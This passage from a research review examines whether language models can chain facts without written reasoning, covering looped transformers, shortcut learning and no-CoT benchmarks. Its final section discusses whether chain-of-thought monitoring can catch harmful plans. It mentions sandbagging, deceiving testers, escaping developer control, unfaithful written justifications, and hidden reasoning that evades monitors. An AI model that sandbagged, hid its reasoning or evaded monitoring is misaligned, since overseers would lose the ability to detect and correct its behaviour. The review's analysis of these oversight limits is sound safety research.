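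Too many repetitions made the answers worse, an effect called overthinking. As repetitions increased, the correct answer's lead over its closest competitor grew to a peak and then shrank. The peak was lower for longer chains, which left less room for error. Training with a random number of repetitions slowed the decline. A new stopping rule ends the loop when the output has almost stopped changing and the model is confident in its answer. These results depended on how training began. With the usual random starting weights, five runs of the same model ranged from no extrapolation to clear gains from extra repetitions.

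### A shortcut in random relations

After training on chains of up to 40 hops, Kohli and colleagues' models performed well on chains of 80, but they had learned to guess from the end of the question instead of following the chain. When the researchers patched a 60-hop example, they found that the answer depended mainly on the last few relations.

Such guessing works because random relations can map different people to the same entity. If Jennifer and Adam both have Frank as their instructor, every chain that continues from "instructor" gives the same answer for both of them. With each additional hop, more starting points merge, and the beginning of the question matters less. Kohli and colleagues rebuilt their dataset so that every relation was a permutation, so no two entities share an object under the same relation. Chains with the same relations but different starting points then never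 merge. All the reported results for long chains come from this version.

Yao and colleagues also drew their relations at random, without this safeguard. In their data, chains that start from two different people and follow the same relations have a 1/50 chance of merging at any given hop in the small dataset and a 1/100 chance in the large one. Over four hops, the chance is 7.8 percent and 3.9 percent, which is too low for the shortcut to explain accuracy near 100 percent. A model that ignored the starting person and made the best possible guess from all four relations would on average score at most 31 percent on the small dataset and 22 percent on the large one. The patching results also show that the successful model uses the bridge entities.

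The shortcut could still have raised some of the low scores, such as the 25 percent that a two-layer network reached on four-hop questions. Neither team tested Yao and colleagues' data for the shortcut, so the size of any effect is unknown.

### When looping fails

Sharing layers makes a fact available at the second hop, but the second pass must also receive the bridge entity in a form it can use. *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied this with two separate networks of 500 entities each. Training included all the single facts from both networks but two-hop questions from only one. A plain looped transformer scored 71.1 percent on unseen combinations in the network with two-hop training questions and 8.3 percent in the other.

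After the first pass, the bridge entity could be read with almost complete certainty in both networks. But the vector that carried it had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vector that represents the same name as an input word (vectors pointing the same way have a similarity of 1). When the researchers mixed the two vectors in roughly equal parts between the passes, both scores approached 100 percent without retraining. Their DiscoLoop model automatically adds the vectors of the predicted words between passes, and it achieved near-perfect accuracy in both networks.

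Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, used the same two-network design and got a much more negative result. With only two two-hop examples for each fact in the composed network, their plain looped transformer, an ordinary 8-layer model and their version of DiscoLoop all scored at most 1.2 percent on uncomposed facts. With four examples per fact, the plain looped transformer reached 100 percent on unseen combinations when it trained only to predict answers, but it never exceeded 7.2 percent on uncomposed facts.

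Earlier successful experiments used more examples per fact. Kohli and colleagues used about 6.8 two-hop examples per fact, and Wang, Yue and colleagues used 12.6 when a network with shared layers slowly learned to use uncomposed facts. Scarce examples are a likely reason for the failure, but the tests also differ in difficulty. Kohli and colleagues withheld 5 percent of the facts in a single network, whereas the two-network test withholds every composition for half of the entities. Zhang and Chen didn't try more than four examples per fact, so their results can't separate the effect of scarce examples from that of the test's difficulty.

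They also ran DiscoLoop 32 times without reproducing its success. In their runs, the first pass memorized the answers to the two-hop training questions, and the second pass copied them instead of using the bridge entity. When they stopped the model from feeding its predicted answer back in at the final position, accuracy on uncomposed facts rose to 97 and 100 percent in two runs. Fu and colleagues didn't report the size of their model or all of their training settings, and the reason for the difference in results remains unknown.

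Zhang and Chen's own looped models, called Baton, feed the bridge entity into the second pass as an input word. Two of the three versions answered questions about uncomposed facts almost perfectly when trained to predict only the answers. Training them to predict every token, as is standard for language models, made this ability unstable. In the version that did best under such training, accuracy on uncomposed facts peaked at 78 percent on average and then fell to 49 percent. During the decline, the model could still find the bridge entity and answer direct questions about the second fact, but it increasingly failed to combine the two.

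## What the result implies for reasoning without written steps

If each extra hop of implicit reasoning takes several times as much training data, AI models may have to keep writing out their longer chains of reasoning, where people can read them. Balesni and colleagues made this argument in 2025. They wrote that two-hop questions are so basic that if models were fundamentally unable to answer them implicitly, many complex tasks would also require a chain of thought. A model planning something harmful would then have to put the plan in writing.

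The argument depends on four assumptions: that large models face the same limits as small ones, that harmful plans require long chains of facts, that a model's written steps reflect how it reached its answer, and that future models will still need text to reason at length. Evidence from 2026 gives some reason to doubt all four.

### What written steps save

A chain of thought turns a k-hop question into k separate lookups, so it doesn't matter whether the training data ever combined the facts or how many other combinations are possible.

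Writing out the steps also lets a smaller network answer multi-hop questions. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) gives designs for transformers that answer every k-hop question about N entities and R relations. The table lists their sizes, up to constant factors. "Inner width" is the width of the small network that updates the vectors in each layer.

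| Design | Layers | Vector length | Inner width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit, facts stored in the layers | k | k + log N + log R | N × R |
| Implicit, answers stored in the entities' vectors | k | Rᵏ log N + k | Rᵏ log N |
| Chain of thought | 1 | R log N + k | R log N |

Yao and colleagues' large dataset has 500 entities and 20 relations, which gives 500 × 20 = 10,000 facts. To answer four-hop questions about them, a network that stores facts in its layers needs a table of all 10,000 in each of its four layers. A network that stores answers in the entities' vectors needs room in each vector for 20⁴ = 160,000 answers. With a chain of thought, each vector only has to hold the entity's 20 direct facts, because writing a bridge entity's name brings that entity's vector into the network for the next hop.

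Only the design that stores every answer grows exponentially with the number of hops. Storing facts in the layers, much like the layer-by-layer lookup in Yao and colleagues' model, takes one more copy of the table per hop, so longer implicit chains need a bigger network but not an exponentially bigger one. The steep growth in Yao and colleagues' experiments was in the data needed to learn a solution, not the space needed to store it.

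Ravfogel and colleagues also trained one-layer transformers on a world of 2,048 entities. With a chain of thought, the models were almost perfect even on four hops with 16 relations. Without one, accuracy fell sharply as hops and relations increased. The comparison put models without a chain of thought at a disadvantage, because the theory's designs for implicit reasoning use one layer per hop and the trained networks had only one layer.

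### How many hops large models can manage

The newest tests concern GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. For *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani (2026) wrote 24 questions and told Astra and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to answer them immediately. Each model answered every question at least 20 times, and OpenAI's interface reported no hidden reasoning. Astra was never less accurate than Sol.

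One question starts with Belgrade and requires finding its international airport, the inventor the airport is named after, the number of letters in the inventor's surname, and the element with that atomic number. Other versions replace "Belgrade" with a description that takes more steps to work out. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Starting point of the question | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
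|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100 | 30 |
| The farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70 | 0 |
| The same, with "the longest river flowing through Ulm" for the Danube | 62 | 4 |
| The same, with "the birth city of Albert Einstein" for Ulm | 20 | 0 |

Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five hops when at least one fact is fairly rare, and Sol two or three. These estimates are rough because the questions are few and unsystematic, and some correct answers may be lucky guesses. For example, most surnames have between four and ten letters, so a model that picks a light element at random will sometimes be right.

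Astra did even better on a lookup task in *Think Fast*, a suite of tests for reasoning without written steps. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) ("CoT" stands for chain of thought) reports that Astra answered all 1,000 questions correctly, including those with ten hops. GPT-5.5 had scored 63 percent. The suite classes this task as abstract reasoning, so the questions probably supply the facts instead of requiring the model to recall them.

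Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, ran a more systematic test of recalled facts in January 2026. Each question starts with a number, such as an element's atomic number or the age at which a famous person died. The number leads to something else, such as the 34th US state to join the union or the winner of a Nobel Prize in a particular year. Longer questions continue to the state's motto or the winner's birthday. Greenblatt chose facts that were unlikely to appear together and made sure always giving the most common answer would score below 5 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 knew 99.7 percent of the individual facts.

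Greenblatt also tried adding filler tokens (text with no useful content) after the question. The filler here was a count from 1 to 300. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | 2 hops | 2 hops with filler | 3 hops | 3 hops with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |

GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored 9.7 percent on two hops and 3.9 percent on three. On four hops, every model was at or near chance.

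The Gemini results are less certain than the others because Google doesn't let users switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt worked around this by supplying the beginning of the model's reply and marking any response that included reasoning as wrong. Gemini could still have reasoned without the interface showing it. Greenblatt put the chance that this had seriously inflated the scores at a little under 10 percent. Gemini's failure on four-hop questions is some evidence against this, because hidden written reasoning should have made them easy.

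Filler tokens give a network more positions to compute at but no extra layers, because its results at those positions don't return to the bottom layer as new text. They may help by giving the model several attempts at the same lookup. The benefit extends beyond factual questions. In Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), filler raised Opus 4.5's accuracy on competition mathematics from 45 to 51 percent. Earlier research had found no benefit for models released before 2024. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 leading models on synthetic reasoning tasks and found that many improved with filler, by up to 13 percentage points.

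None of these tests varied the amount of training data, so they can't show whether the need for data grows exponentially in large models. They do show that extra hops remain difficult and that the number of hops models can handle is rising quickly. On Yao and colleagues' large dataset, adding two hops required a hundred times as many training questions. If the same rate applied to Sol and Astra, Astra would have needed roughly a hundred times as many examples of combined facts as Sol. OpenAI describes Astra's training data only in general terms, but a change in architecture or training method seems a likelier explanation for the improvement than so much extra data.

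### Which facts a model can combine

A model that can reason over several hops may still be unable to do so with a particular fact. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, using 100,000 invented people and the same architecture as Yao and colleagues. Each person had a biography with six facts, plus a friend and an enemy. The training text included both biographies and two-hop statements, such as the birthday of someone's friend, for one group of people, but only biographies for the other. No friend or enemy link connected the two groups. They then trained the model further on questions about three quarters of the first group.

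The best version correctly answered 76 percent of two-hop questions about the rest of the first group. For the second group, two-hop accuracy stayed at 1 or 2 percent with all nine kinds of training text, even though the best version correctly answered 82 percent of direct questions about these people. The models failed on three-hop questions about both groups, but the added training text never went beyond two hops.

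When the model trained only on two-hop statements that named the bridge entity, accuracy stayed at 2 percent, so seeing the intermediate step in writing did not by itself teach the model to answer without it. Statements that omitted the bridge entity raised accuracy to 54 percent in ordinary English and 71 percent in a structured format.

Karmim and colleagues suspect that the model learned associations about particular people instead of a general way to combine facts. Yao and colleagues' results don't conflict with this, because their tests used new combinations of facts that had already appeared in other combinations during training.

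Balesni and colleagues found that a large pretrained model can sometimes answer a multi-hop question using a fact it has never seen in such a question. They taught Llama 3 8B invented facts about fictional people, such as someone's favorite programming language, and then asked who had created that language. Across 17 sets of facts, the model correctly answered about 20 percent of the two-hop questions without written steps. It could recall over 99 percent of the invented facts and about 65 percent of the real facts needed for the second step. No document connects these fictional people to the answers, so the model must have combined the two facts. When both facts were invented, accuracy was no better than chance.

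Balesni and colleagues don't explain why one real fact makes such a difference, but Zhang and colleagues' experiments with small models suggest a reason. Those models could use a fact that training had never combined with another as the first hop, but not as the second. Pretraining text has probably used facts about who created real programming languages as second hops many times, whereas an invented spouse's birthplace is new. A shortage of examples may also have contributed to the difference. When both facts were invented, the training set used each fact in at most one two-hop question, though in many paraphrases, whereas Yao and colleagues trained their models on several two-hop questions per fact.

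Implicit reasoning in large models may therefore be strongest on familiar subjects and weakest on facts learned recently from a few documents. Facts in the prompt are different, because the model doesn't have to recall them. When Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 tables of all the relevant facts and repeated the question and tables, the model correctly answered every two-hop and three-hop question and over 75 percent of four-hop questions.

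### What this means for oversight

There is good evidence that written reasoning helps people supervise models. In tests reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a second model was much better at working out what Astra had done when it could read Astra's chain of thought than when it saw only Astra's actions. It generally did better still when the chain was longer. OpenAI also found that when Astra needed written reasoning to complete a task, it didn't seem able to hide that reasoning in unrelated text. So readers can learn more from a model's written steps if more tasks require them.

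Long factual chains still seem to be among these tasks. Subramani points out that Astra fails on some questions that a person who knew the facts could answer in under two minutes. On mathematics, by contrast, the UK AI Security Institute estimated Astra's time horizon without a chain of thought at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. A model's time horizon is the time people need for tasks at which it succeeds half the time.

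Multi-hop questions are therefore a poor guide to what a model can do implicitly in other areas. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, Astra scored 55 percent without written steps, while GPT-5.5 scored 1 percent. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compared 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on a wide range of tasks. Its median forecast was that time horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra's is probably 15 to 40 minutes already. But Astra got nearly everything right on ten of the tests, so the estimate adds ten imaginary, harder tests and assumes Astra would score zero on them. Without them, the same calculation gives 2.5 hours.

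It is also unclear how many hops a harmful plan would need. Balesni and colleagues note that a model trying to exploit a flaw in its training, or to deceive its testers, might find most of the relevant facts in its prompt or know them very well. Subramani guesses that simple sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) would take at most three hops, sandbagging that people can't detect would take more, and escaping a developer's control would take many. If these guesses are right, a limit of a few hops would restrict elaborate plans much more than simple deception.

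Even when a model has to write out its reasoning, the text may leave out what influenced the answer. In one of OpenAI's tests, Health Queries: Patient Opinion, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its written reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification. Astra's chains of thought were also less informative than Sol's overall, mostly because they were shorter and sometimes empty, as one would expect from a model that can do more without writing.

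The last assumption, that models will continue to need text for long reasoning, depends on their architecture. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes Astra as a looped transformer, which does part of its reasoning without putting it into words. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues replied that the original news report had caused undue alarm and that OpenAI had limited its use of looping. Subramani suspects that even limited looping helps a lot, because on each pass the model can again try to retrieve a fact from its early layers. Kohli and colleagues' small looped models, which learned chains of more than 20 hops, make this plausible, but they don't show that looping caused Astra's improvement.

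Reasoning in hidden states may still be readable. Yao and colleagues' probes could identify every bridge entity in a four-hop chain, and OpenAI is investigating monitors that read a model's internal activity. However, the researchers knew the correct intermediate answers and could train the probes on them. A monitor for a large model would have to recognize steps that nobody had labeled in advance. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought. In the system card, OpenAI warns that if future models show similar declines, it will probably soon lose much of its confidence that current monitoring can detect many kinds of misbehavior.
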